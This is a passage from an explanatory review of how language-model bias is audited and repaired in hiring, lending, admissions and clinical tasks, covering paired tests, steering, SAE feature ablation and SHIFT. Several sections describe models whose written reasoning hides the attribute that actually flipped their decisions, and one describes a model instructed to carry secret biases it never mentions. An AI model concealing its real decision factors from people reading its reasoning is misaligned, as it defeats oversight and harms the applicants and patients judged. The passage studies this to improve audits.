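Arcuschin and colleagues also give each effect a 95% confidence interval, and 17 of the 52 intervals include zero, even though the findings had passed such a strict test. This is probably because they calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for two separate groups and ignores the pairing. For the ethnicity effect, it gives a range of 2.7 to 9.3 points, whereas the flip counts above give about 4.4 to 7.6. So the intervals are probably too wide, and they are not a good reason to doubt the findings.

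### What the models favoured

The audit reported 52 biases, with an average size of 3.4 points.

| Task | Favoured version | Models affected | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | female | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black, or a Black-sounding name | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | fluent in Spanish | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | female | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | ethnic minority | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
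| Loans | minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
| Loans | fluent English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | female | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | ethnic minority | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial, ethnic or religious bias favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this. The hiring task used a single technical job, so it can't show whether the models would also favour women applying for nursing jobs.

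The 52 findings overlap because the audit often tests one attribute in several ways. For example, the four gender findings for Claude Sonnet 4 in hiring all come from edits to the same set of résumés.

A reported bias is also not necessarily larger than an unreported one. In a follow-up, the researchers rewrote the pairs for nine hiring attributes three times and ran them on Gemma 3 12B with the randomness in its answers switched off. The four attributes that the main audit had reported as biases shifted decisions by 1.6 points on average. The other five, including willingness to relocate and a professional email address, shifted them by 2.0. Gemma 3 12B is only one model, and the main audit had found only one hiring bias in it, for African-American names. Still, an auditor should look at Δ for every attribute tested, not only those that pass the threshold.

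### Biases missing from the reasoning

In the religion test, Claude Sonnet 4 received pairs of loan applications with identical finances. In one published pair, its reasoning described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of all flipped decisions, well below the 30% limit.

Another pair concerned a janitor who reported an annual income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude's reasoning raised the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, the reasoning called the same figure "a strong income level". Either explanation sounds plausible by itself, so a reader would have to see both to notice the problem. (The written reasoning of medical models can be unfaithful in a similar way.)

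Dropping the attributes that a model cites makes sense in a study of whether monitoring its reasoning would work, but it's a serious omission in a bias audit because it hides some of the largest effects. A local address raised one model's acceptance rate in hiring by 20 points, and in a separate test, fluent English raised it by 21.5 points. The model cited the address in every case where the decision flipped and the English in 79% of responses, so the audit discarded both. Both may be legitimate reasons, but no one can judge that without knowing about them.

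The audit reported no biases in admissions for Grok 4.1 Fast, but it had dropped 69 of the 79 attributes before testing because Grok's reasoning mentioned them so often. In one case, Grok inferred from an applicant's name that she probably belonged to an underrepresented minority and wrote that this "adds diversity value". Finding no unmentioned biases may therefore mean only that the model's biases appear in its reasoning.

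### Gaps in the list and faults in the edits

The audit tests only attributes that o3 proposes. To check how well it detects known biases, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour applicants for each of 20 attributes without mentioning this in its reasoning. The audit found 34 of the 40 secret biases and got the direction right each time. It missed the other six because the model that checks the reasoning misclassified them as mentioned.

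This is a good detection rate for a very easy kind of bias. The instructions told Gemma always to approve one version and always to reject the other, which should produce a far larger effect than three points. All 20 attributes came from the audit's own list, so the test could not reveal attributes missing from that list. Repeated runs give some idea of how reliably the audit finds natural biases. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, the audit found a gender bias every time, biases for formal tone and fluent English four times, and a bias for minority ethnicity twice.

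Edits that change several things at once are just as troublesome. GPT-5.2 rejected 235 of 556 proposed attributes for this reason, including 167 of the 257 proposed for hiring. For example, when GPT-4.1-mini varied a school's prestige by replacing Harvard with a community college, it also changed the bachelor's degree to a lower qualification. Longer résumés also listed more achievements, so a preference for them could be reasonable.

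Some faulty edits probably remain. In the published example of a bias towards formal tone, the casual applicant wants money to relax on vacation, while the formal one wants a vacation so that the family can recharge. Gemma 3 27B may have responded to the mention of family as well as the tone. The Spanish result is also ambiguous, because Spanish fluency is both a skill and a hint about ethnicity. Arcuschin and colleagues compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin, using 200 pairs for each language on four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in all four, while the effects of French and German lay between −2.5 and 2.0. This suggests that the models responded to ethnicity, but none of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

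### Results that depend on the applicants

Δ is specific to a model and a set of applications, so it may not carry over to another set. Formal tone helped in loan applications but had no clear effect in hiring.

Testing more attributes can also make each bias harder to detect. Arcuschin and colleagues tested 281 attributes on the loan decisions of Gemma 2 9B, including the demographic groups from an older bias benchmark called SALT. They found no significant demographic bias at a threshold of 0.05/281, or 0.00018. Female applicants had an advantage of 2.2 points (*p* = 0.003), and African-American applicants had an advantage of 1.8 points in one version of the race test (*p* = 0.002). Either would have counted as a bias if it had been the only attribute tested.

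New York City requires a simpler calculation, usually on real applicants. Under its Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, defines the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In its example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), which gives a ratio of 0.84. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, note that Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. They examined 116 of these audits and found that many tools could fall below 0.8 once applicants of unknown race or sex were taken into account.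 Real applicants also differ in more than race or sex, so the ratio can't show what caused a gap. The ratio can also stay well above 0.8 when a paired test would show a gap. For example, acceptance rates of 52% and 48% for otherwise identical applications give a ratio of 0.92. The state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Another law firm's alert, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to make an inventory of such tools.

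Neither the paired test nor the impact ratio locates a cause inside the model, so neither could show whether the cause is one strong feature or twenty weak ones, as in the invented Model B.

### Bias that returned with realistic details

Arcuschin and colleagues took their résumés from a study that did look inside the models, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Earlier researchers had reported that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove racial and gender bias from its hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks first tried four such instructions with a short, simple prompt, and the bias almost vanished.

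They then added details a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The bias came back even though the anti-bias instructions stayed in place. Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 points to 11. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but it returned with the top-10% rule.

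All the biases favoured Black and female candidates. The largest averaged 12 points across the four anti-bias instructions, and the gap reached 15 points with some individual instructions. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was responsible, but deleting it made little difference. They read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision had flipped and found no mention of race or gender as a factor.

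Part of the increase may come from the change in acceptance rates. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one. In Model B, a fixed push on the score changed more decisions near 50% than near 0% or 100%. The same should apply here, which makes an audit that accepts nearly everyone a poor test of bias. A push that changes the acceptance rate by 11 points when it is around 40% would change it by only about 5 points around 87%. Karvonen and Marks measured about 2 points with the simple prompt, so the shift in acceptance rates could explain only part of the increase.

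### Editing the race and gender directions

To repair the models, Karvonen and Marks looked for directions in their internal activity that represented race and gender. They ran each model on a separate set of synthetic texts, averaged its activity for each of the two racial groups, and subtracted one average from the other. They then rescaled the result so that naturally variable entries did not dominate, giving a direction *u* of length 1. They found a gender direction in the same way.

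Write ⟨*h*, *u*⟩ for how far the activity *h* lies along *u*, and *b* for the midpoint between the two groups' averages on that scale. The edit replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (⟨*h*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

If the averages are 3 for one group and 1 for the other, *b* is 2, and the edit moves every reading to 2. The part of the activity at right angles to *u* stays the same. The researchers applied the edit for both race and gender, at every layer and every token. They chose the midpoint because setting the readings to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

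In all four open models that the researchers edited, the bias fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The edit also worked when a college was the only clue to race. For those tests, the researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni group from either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or Georgetown or Emory. A paired test alone can't show whether a model responds to race or to something else about the college, such as its prestige. But the researchers had derived the race direction from other texts, so the edit's success here is evidence that race accounts for much of the effect.

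The side effects varied between models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B but by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. With the simple prompt, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points, but with the realistic prompt, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%.

Karvonen and Marks mainly attribute such changes to the removal of bias, but that probably can't explain all of a 13.5-point rise. Even if the gaps by race and by gender were both 12 points, the largest average over the four instructions, raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would add only 6 points for each, or 12 in total. The edit seems to have made Gemma 3 12B more lenient in general, which an auditor who looked only at Δ would not notice.

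The paired tests found the bias and measured the repair, but the repair itself required changing the model's internals. Nobody had to describe what any unit represents, because the directions came from texts with known demographic attributes. Other researchers have removed gender information from a classifier by ablating SAE features, which does require someone to interpret them. Relying on known attributes means the method can only remove a bias that somebody already suspects.

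Karvonen and Marks also tried to use SAE features to predict bias before it appeared. In models that looked fair with the simple prompt, they ranked features by estimated effect on the choice between "yes" and "no". Models with more race and gender features near the top seemed to become more biased in the realistic tests. But the researchers had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, so they drew no firm conclusion. Their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

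## Race features in medical language models

Karvonen and Marks removed most of the racial bias from hiring decisions without describing any individual units. SAE features come with descriptions, so an auditor could look for the ones labelled with race and switch them off, which seems easier to understand. Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried this on medical tasks in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* They found a feature that tracked race and measured a racial bias in the same models, but switching the feature off left most of the bias in place.

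### A feature that tracks race

Ahsan and Wallace used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, with ready-made SAEs that split the activity of each model's middle layer into about 16,000 features. Their texts were discharge summaries, which doctors at a Boston hospital wrote when patients left. All the patients had reported their race as Black or white.

For each summary, the researchers recorded each feature's highest activation on any token. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's race from these 16,000 numbers, with an absolute-value penalty like the one Wong and colleagues used. In both models, the most predictive feature was one for African-American ethnicity, which they call the "Black latent".

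AUROC measures how well this one feature separates Black patients from white patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen Black patient's summary activates the feature more than a randomly chosen white patient's does, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the feature scored 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, but those mentions could account for more of these scores than that figure suggests, so the scores may not show that the feature picks up subtler clues. If a tenth of the patients were Black and every mention of race concerned one of them, 43% of the Black patients' summaries would mention it. A feature that responded only to these mentions would then score 0.43 + 0.57/2, or about 0.72.

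The passages that activate the feature most are better evidence that it responds to more than explicit mentions of race. Some contain the words "Black" or "African-American", and others concern conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. The feature also activates strongly on passages about cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

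### Descriptions that depend on the text

The SAE features already had descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website, but many were misleading for medical text. One feature, labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", was often active on mentions of heart-valve replacements. Another, supposedly about highway development, was active on words such as "bypass", which in a hospital usually refers to blood vessels.

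Neither label is exactly wrong, but an auditor who searched the labels for surgery or blood flow would have missed both features. The first feature seems to respond to the replacement of parts, and its label was based on general text that mentioned machines more often than heart valves.

Ahsan and Wallace therefore rewrote the descriptions using Paulo and colleagues' pipeline. For each feature, they gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B the ten medical passages that activated the feature most and ten that did not activate it. The new description of the "vehicle maintenance" feature referred to medical procedures and replacements, "often involving valves or other devices".

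The new descriptions fit the medical text better, but they can still omit what matters most to an audit. In the smaller model, the description of the Black feature mentions only the term "African-American". The researchers found the feature's associations with cocaine and prison by reading the passages.

### Turning the feature up

Because the feature was active on passages about violence, Ahsan and Wallace tested whether steering with it would make the models see patients as violent. They gave each model 500 accounts of hospital stays. The model had to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain its answer. If *z*ᵣ is the activation of the Black feature and *z*ₘₐₓ that of the most active feature, steering replaces *z*ᵣ with

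*z*ᵣ′ = *z*ᵣ + α*z*ₘₐₓ

and converts the features back into the model's activity.

Steering raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. The smaller model also described every patient as Black, and the larger one did so in 78% of its answers. A search for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial" found none in either model's explanations. In one example, the steered model justified its "yes" by citing the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

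Turning up the feature can therefore change the answer without the written reasoning revealing the change. It is less clear that race caused it. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and trouble with the police, so turning it up may have suggested violence directly, as well as making the model treat the patient as Black. Asking the belligerence question twice, with only the patient's stated race changed, would help separate the two effects, but the study's paired tests used other questions.

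The size of the effect also depends on the strength, α. The researchers chose α on 100 separate accounts by dividing the share of "yes" answers by a measure of how unnatural the text had become. This favours strengths that produce many "yes" answers, so the effects of 51 and 80 points show what the feature can do at a strength chosen this way, not what a mention of race usually does.

For comparison, they steered with a feature for white patients, which changed the share of "yes" answers by −1 and 9 points. But they took that feature from a later layer, because the candidates in the middle layer were active on any use of "white", including "white blood cell". The difference between the groups may therefore be partly due to the choice of layer.

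### Turning it off in invented cases

Ahsan and Wallace first tested the opposite intervention on a simple task, asking the models to invent a short case description of a patient with a given condition, including the patient's race. They chose conditions on which the Black feature was strongly active and generated 500 cases for each. The table gives the percentage of invented patients who were Black.

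| Condition | Model | Unchanged | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88 | 64 | 46 |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85 | 71 | 52 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99 | 84 | 73 |

Ablation lowered the share by an average of 34 points, and the instruction lowered it by 18. With 500 cases per figure, chance could explain only a few points. Some of the drop from ablation might come from the SAE, because the ablated model ran on the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of its activity. The comparison doesn't include a run with the reconstruction but no ablation.

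The share of invented patients of a given race should match the share among real patients with the condition, so a lower share isn't always better. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2026) makes this comparison for five widely used models. All five deviated from US figures when they invented patients, and GPT-4.1 was the closest overall.

### Turning it off on real notes

In three of the four harder tasks, the models read accounts of real hospital stays and assessed whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse, high blood pressure in pregnancy or fibroids. The researchers made two versions of each account, one with "African-American" inserted and one with "white". The fourth task used Q-Pain, a set of invented cases in which every patient should receive pain relief. For these cases, the researchers changed the patient's name as well as the stated race.

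Ahsan and Wallace measured the bias before the model committed itself to an answer. Write *g* for the logit (the model's score) of the answer "Yes" minus the logit of "No". The race gap is then

*g*(Black version) − *g*(white version)

averaged over all pairs. A positive gap means that the model leans further towards "yes" for Black patients.

For the ablation, the researchers searched the rewritten descriptions for anything about race or ethnicity instead of relying on the single feature from the classifier. They removed false positives by hand and switched off all the remaining features, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger.

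| Task | Model | Race gap | Change in the race gap after ablation | Average relative change in *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | none | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 0.03 smaller | 1.1% |
| Pain relief | 2B | 0.17 | none | 0.01% |
| Fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 0.05 smaller | 2.9% |
| Pain relief | 9B | −0.20 | none | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant before the ablation, but their direction varied. The smaller model leaned towards pain relief for Black patients, and the larger one leaned against it.

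The last column is the measure that Ahsan and Wallace emphasise, the fractional logit difference decrease:

1 − *g*(ablated)/*g*(original)

A percentage change in *g* is easy to misread, because *g* measures the model's whole preference for "yes" over "no", most of which has nothing to do with race. Suppose *g* is 5.00 for the Black version of a note and 4.85 for the white version. An ablation that removed the entire race gap by lowering 5.00 to 4.85 would change *g* by 3%. An ablation that lowered both values by 1 would change *g* by about 20% without changing the race gap.

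The change in the race gap is therefore better evidence that the ablation failed than the small percentages, which don't prove it. Ablation removed about a tenth of the gap for fibroids, a sixth for high blood pressure, and nothing measurable in the other three tests. Extending it to five layers barely changed the percentages in the last column.

As in the invented Model B, gaps of this size change few decisions unless the model is nearly undecided, so they are much easier to detect in the logits than in the answers. This may partly explain why tests of newer models found so little. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran Q-Pain and six other pain cases on 17 models in November 2026, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and looked at the answers, not the logits. None of their 1,386 comparisons with a white male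 patient remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Six differences passed a weaker correction within a single model and setting, and in all six, Black patients received a higher pain rating or more opioids. In more than half of the settings on Q-Pain, the model offered the white male patient an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for a difference. Young and Matthews also found that changing the patient's identity altered a model's answer only slightly more often than asking the same question again did.

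### Why steering and ablation disagree

Steering and ablation measure different things about the same feature. Ablation can only remove what the feature contributes where it is already active, which may be on a single word, whereas steering can add activation that the text would never produce. Suppose each unit of activation on a token adds 0.01 to *g*. If the feature has an activation of 5 on the word "African-American" and 0 elsewhere, ablating it lowers *g* by 0.05. Adding 5 on each of 400 tokens would raise *g* by 20, if the effects added up.

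A feature can thus change a model's output without causing its bias in ordinary use. This limits what a doctor could learn from seeing that the feature is active. In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, Ahsan describes the activation of a race-related feature as a sign that race "is being factored in and it's informing the output". The steering result means this is possible, but the ablation result gives little reason to believe it in any particular case. The feature also responds to mentions of cocaine, so it could be active on a white patient's notes.

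If these features don't produce the bias, something else does. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race has a fairly compact representation in simple tasks, but is more dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts in realistic ones. Removing the representation of race might then also remove medical information. An auditor would also have to decide whether each active medical feature was "race in disguise", the kind of question the SAE was meant to settle.

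Two other studies support the first half of this explanation. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that information about a patient's gender was concentrated in a few middle layers, while information about race was more spread out. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) found neurons for race in three other open models. Some matched explicit labels such as "Black", while others matched countries, languages or surnames.

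Hu and colleagues also asked the models to guess a patient's race from indirect clues. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Forcing the neurons for explicit labels strongly in the opposite direction corrected about 80% of its errors. Doing the same to the neurons for indirect clues helped less, even though Llama's indirect "Asian" neurons had been more active, so activity was a poor guide to influence here too. But the task was to name a race, and the neurons were in the last four layers, close to the output, so they might matter much less when the question is about fibroids.

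A simpler explanation is that Ahsan and Wallace ablated the wrong features. They chose features by their descriptions, so they would have missed one labelled with a disease even if it carried most of the bias. In the invented Model B, the same procedure would find nothing. They could have tested this explanation by ranking all 16,000 features by their effect on the race gap, regardless of label.

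The SAEs may also be at fault. Google trained them on the base versions of Gemma 2, but the experiments used versions trained to follow instructions. Switching features off cannot remove information that an SAE fails to reconstruct, because no feature represents it. Features may also miss many of the texts they should respond to, as Tian and colleagues found.

One way to distinguish these explanations is to look for race without an SAE. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, did this for admissions and hiring decisions in Gemma 2B, which predates Gemma 2. They searched for a group of directions such that copying one applicant's activity along them into another's would change the decision in the same way as swapping the applicants' names. The search worked best with 500 of the 2,048 available dimensions.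 Replacing each applicant's values along those directions with the average over all races reduced the bias by 37% to 57%.

The 500 dimensions fit the idea that race is spread out, but the result also shows that changing a model's internal activity can remove much of its bias. Karvonen and Marks needed only one direction for race at each layer. An SAE can divide one direction among several features, so race could be spread over many SAE features without being spread over many directions. But neither team tested hospital notes, and Nguyen and Tan found that their directions could stop working when they changed the prompt's format or stated race explicitly. The obvious next experiment is to apply both methods to Ahsan and Wallace's notes.

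Ablation may also be the wrong repair even when it targets the right features. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that models with safety training sometimes fail to represent race in their early layers when a text is ambiguous, and show more stereotyped word associations as a result. They suspect that a model has to represent race before its safety training can take effect. Their remedy therefore strengthens the representation of race instead of removing it.

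### A race direction without a race gap

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found the reverse case in mortgage decisions, where a model had no measurable bias but contained a direction that could create it. They tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The approval rates were 27.1% and 27.3%. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one, a difference well within chance.

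They then steered the model along the direction from its average activity for white names to its average for Black names. At the highest strength, steering in the middle layers turned nearly all of the 32 approved applications with white names in their sample into denials. Steering in the opposite direction on denied applications with Black names produced few approvals. In another model, Qwen2.5, the asymmetry was reversed.

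The highest steering strength was 40 times the average difference between the two groups, so this experiment pushed the model much further than changing a name does. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann steered along the difference between two sets of names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. But that difference was also much smaller, so multiplying it by the same number gave a weaker push. A direction unrelated to race but of equal length would have been a better control. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that late layers of Gemma 3 responded poorly to steering, which is another reason for caution about Ahsan and Wallace's "white" feature.

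Tripathy and Buckmann looked for the same information with newer SAEs at four layers and found no features related to race. An auditor with only the SAEs would have concluded that the model ignored race. It did ignore race in its decisions, but its internal activity still contained information about race.

That hidden information can matter if somebody changes the prompt. The researchers used another language model to search for instructions that would create a racial gap without openly asking for one. The most effective prompt reduced approvals to 10.0% for applicants with Black names, against 37.6% for those with white names. It told the model to consider what the applicant's name and region implied about "social credibility", so it came close to requesting the bias. A prompt that mentioned neither names nor race still produced approval rates of 7.8% and 15.6% for the two groups. A paired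 test with the original prompt would not have detected these gaps, just as Karvonen and Marks's test with a simple hiring prompt missed the bias that returned when they added realistic details.

### Repairs that don't use a race feature

Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better than ablation on Ahsan and Wallace's realistic tasks. The instruction significantly reduced the race gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the model lean towards "yes" for white patients. Ahsan says in the Northeastern University article that such instructions make an unbiased answer more likely but do not guarantee one.

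The instruction may also change correct answers. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B about 16 diseases in discharge summaries. Changing one gender word altered between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease, although gender was never relevant. An instruction to rely only on clinical findings corrected 12.9% of the model's errors but made 2.8% of its correct answers wrong. Because correct answers were far more common, the model made 126 more errors overall. In Nguyen and Tan's experiments, some instructions made Gemma 2B reject every applicant, which eliminated the racial gap but made the model useless.

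Sakib and colleagues had more success with a method that uses the model's internal activity but doesn't require identifying which attribute causes the problem. It tracks the preference for "yes" or "no" from layer to layer. If the preference grows, the method strengthens it. If early layers favour "yes" but the preference doesn't grow, the method counteracts it, and if early and late layers favour different answers, it makes no change. This corrected 17.7% of errors and made 1.3% of correct answers wrong. For high blood pressure, the share of answers that changed with the gender word fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, which is still high.

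Another option is to remove suspicious words from the training text. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied a smaller model that predicts whether a patient will go home the day after spine surgery. Doctors' notes often contain phrases such as "likely home tomorrow", which let the model base its prediction on the doctor's plan instead of the patient's condition. This bias is unrelated to race. They scored each word's contribution to the predictions with SHAP, a standard method for this, then masked high-scoring words that were also on a prepared list of discharge terms and retrained the model.

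The new model's probabilities were closer to the outcomes, with their average squared error (the Brier score) falling from 0.093 to 0.071. But its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85, and it identified 57% of the next-day discharges instead of 68%. Losing a shortcut would be expected to lower the AUROC, but so would losing useful information, and some of the masked words may have reflected sound clinical judgement. Cho and colleagues did not train a version with randomly chosen words masked, so the better probabilities might have come from masking in general rather than from removing those particular words.

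## Removing gender from a profession classifier

Ahsan and Wallace's ablation left most of the race gap in place, but an earlier experiment with SAE features removed nearly all of a classifier's reliance on gender. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a profession classifier that relied mostly on gender, then switched off 55 features. They also tried the repair with neurons, and other researchers later turned it into a standard test of SAEs, so it is a good case for examining whether better features lead to better results on bias.

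### Male professors and female nurses

The experiment used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could separate the two professions by gender alone. Marks and colleagues chose this worst case partly because they worried about AI safety. If good behaviour and an overseer's approval fit a model's training data equally well, the data can't determine which one the model learns to pursue.

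The linear classifier read the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers had trained SAEs at several points in every layer. Their method, SHIFT, starts by estimating how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the biased training data. Ablating the features one at a time would take too long, so they used gradients, which measure how fast the classifier's error changes with a feature's activation. If *g* is the average gradient between zero and the actual activation *a*, ablating the feature changes the error by about −*ga*.

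This left 67 features with a large enough effect. For each one, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies.

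The balanced test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The "oracle" is a classifier trained on balanced data. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Female professors and male nurses correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 91.1 |
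| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 84.2 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 52.3 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 93.6 |

An answer "matches gender" if it is "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. A classifier that ignored gender would score 50% on this measure. The last column follows from the other two, because the two measures always agree for male professors and female nurses and always disagree for everyone else. If *P* is the profession accuracy and *G* is the share of answers that match gender, the accuracy on female professors and male nurses is *P* − *G* + 0.5.

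The original classifier got three-quarters of this group wrong, although it classified 99% of the male professors and female nurses correctly. SHIFT removed most of this difference in accuracy. After retraining, the classifier matched the oracle's accuracy, even though gender still predicted every training label. The classifier apparently had to learn from the remaining features because the gender features had been removed.

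### Features that people can read and features that separate cleanly

SAE features might help here because people can interpret them and because ablating them may remove gender without removing much else. Marks and colleagues gave up on running SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they used the gender labels of the balanced set to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Ablating those neurons raised the profession accuracy to only 75.5%, while ablating 55 features chosen the same way raised it to 88.5%.

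Nobody had to interpret a unit in either of those tests, so the 13-point difference must have another cause. The features probably separated gender from profession more cleanly, but 55 neurons may also have been too few. In a grammar task from the same paper, fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's behaviour, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

Being able to read the features also mattered. The 55 features the researchers chose themselves worked as well as those chosen using gender labels, which would not be available in a real case. A method without SAEs came fairly close, reaching 83.3%. It let the classifier see only how well the model's activity matched each concept on a list.

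SHIFT may have worked better than the ablation in the medical models because Marks and colleagues measured the features' effects before interpreting any features, whereas Ahsan and Wallace searched the descriptions first. The task was also easier, since the classifier had just learned one strong shortcut, and the SAEs covered every layer. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the gender test on three language models with a faster feature-selection method and reported profession accuracies comparable to SHIFT's or slightly better.

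### Turning the repair into a score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT to measure how good an SAE is. Their score, now usually called spurious correlation removal, is

(*A*abl − *A*base)/(*A*oracle − *A*base)

where *A*base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, *A*abl is its accuracy after ablation, and *A*oracle is the oracle's accuracy. Suppose the accuracy is 0.60 before ablation and 0.80 after it, and the oracle reaches 0.90. The score is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, so the ablation recovered two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the bias. By the same formula, SHIFT without retraining scores 0.86, and the 55 neurons score 0.44.

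Two repairs with the same score can leave very different amounts of bias. In the example, one repair might bring the accuracy to 80% for all four groups. Another might reach 99% for male professors and female nurses but only 61% for female professors and male nurses. Both average 80% accuracy and score 0.67, but only the first removes the bias. The first also loses some information about profession that the second keeps.

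To choose features automatically, the researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They then rank each feature by

(*d* · *p*)(*ā*₁ − *ā*₀)

where *d* is the feature's direction, *p* is the probe's weights, and *ā*₁ and *ā*₀ are the feature's average activations on the two kinds of text. A feature with *d* · *p* = 0.5 and average activations of 2.0 for women and 0.4 for men gets 0.8. One with *d* · *p* = 0.9 and averages of 1.1 and 1.0 gets only 0.09, because it is almost equally active for both.

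In one version, the probe is the biased classifier itself, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces the person who reads the features. Claude rates how closely each feature relates to gender and to profession, from 0 to 4. Its agreement with the researchers was only moderate for gender, with a Cohen's κ of 0.44 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers had adjusted Claude's instructions using 60 features they labelled by hand, so agreement on new features could be lower.

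The other version replaces the judge with a probe trained on gender labels. It takes seconds, and its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the judge-based scores. It became the usual version, but nobody examines the features when using it. A high score therefore means that ablating a few features removes much of the influence of gender, but doesn't show that a person could have found those features.

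### SAEs that score well on other tests

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), mostly the same team, included this score in a larger set of tests called *SAEBench*. They compared over 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that gains on the usual measures did not reliably improve results on practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, were slightly worse than others at rebuilding a model's activity from a few features, but were the best at removing spurious correlations.

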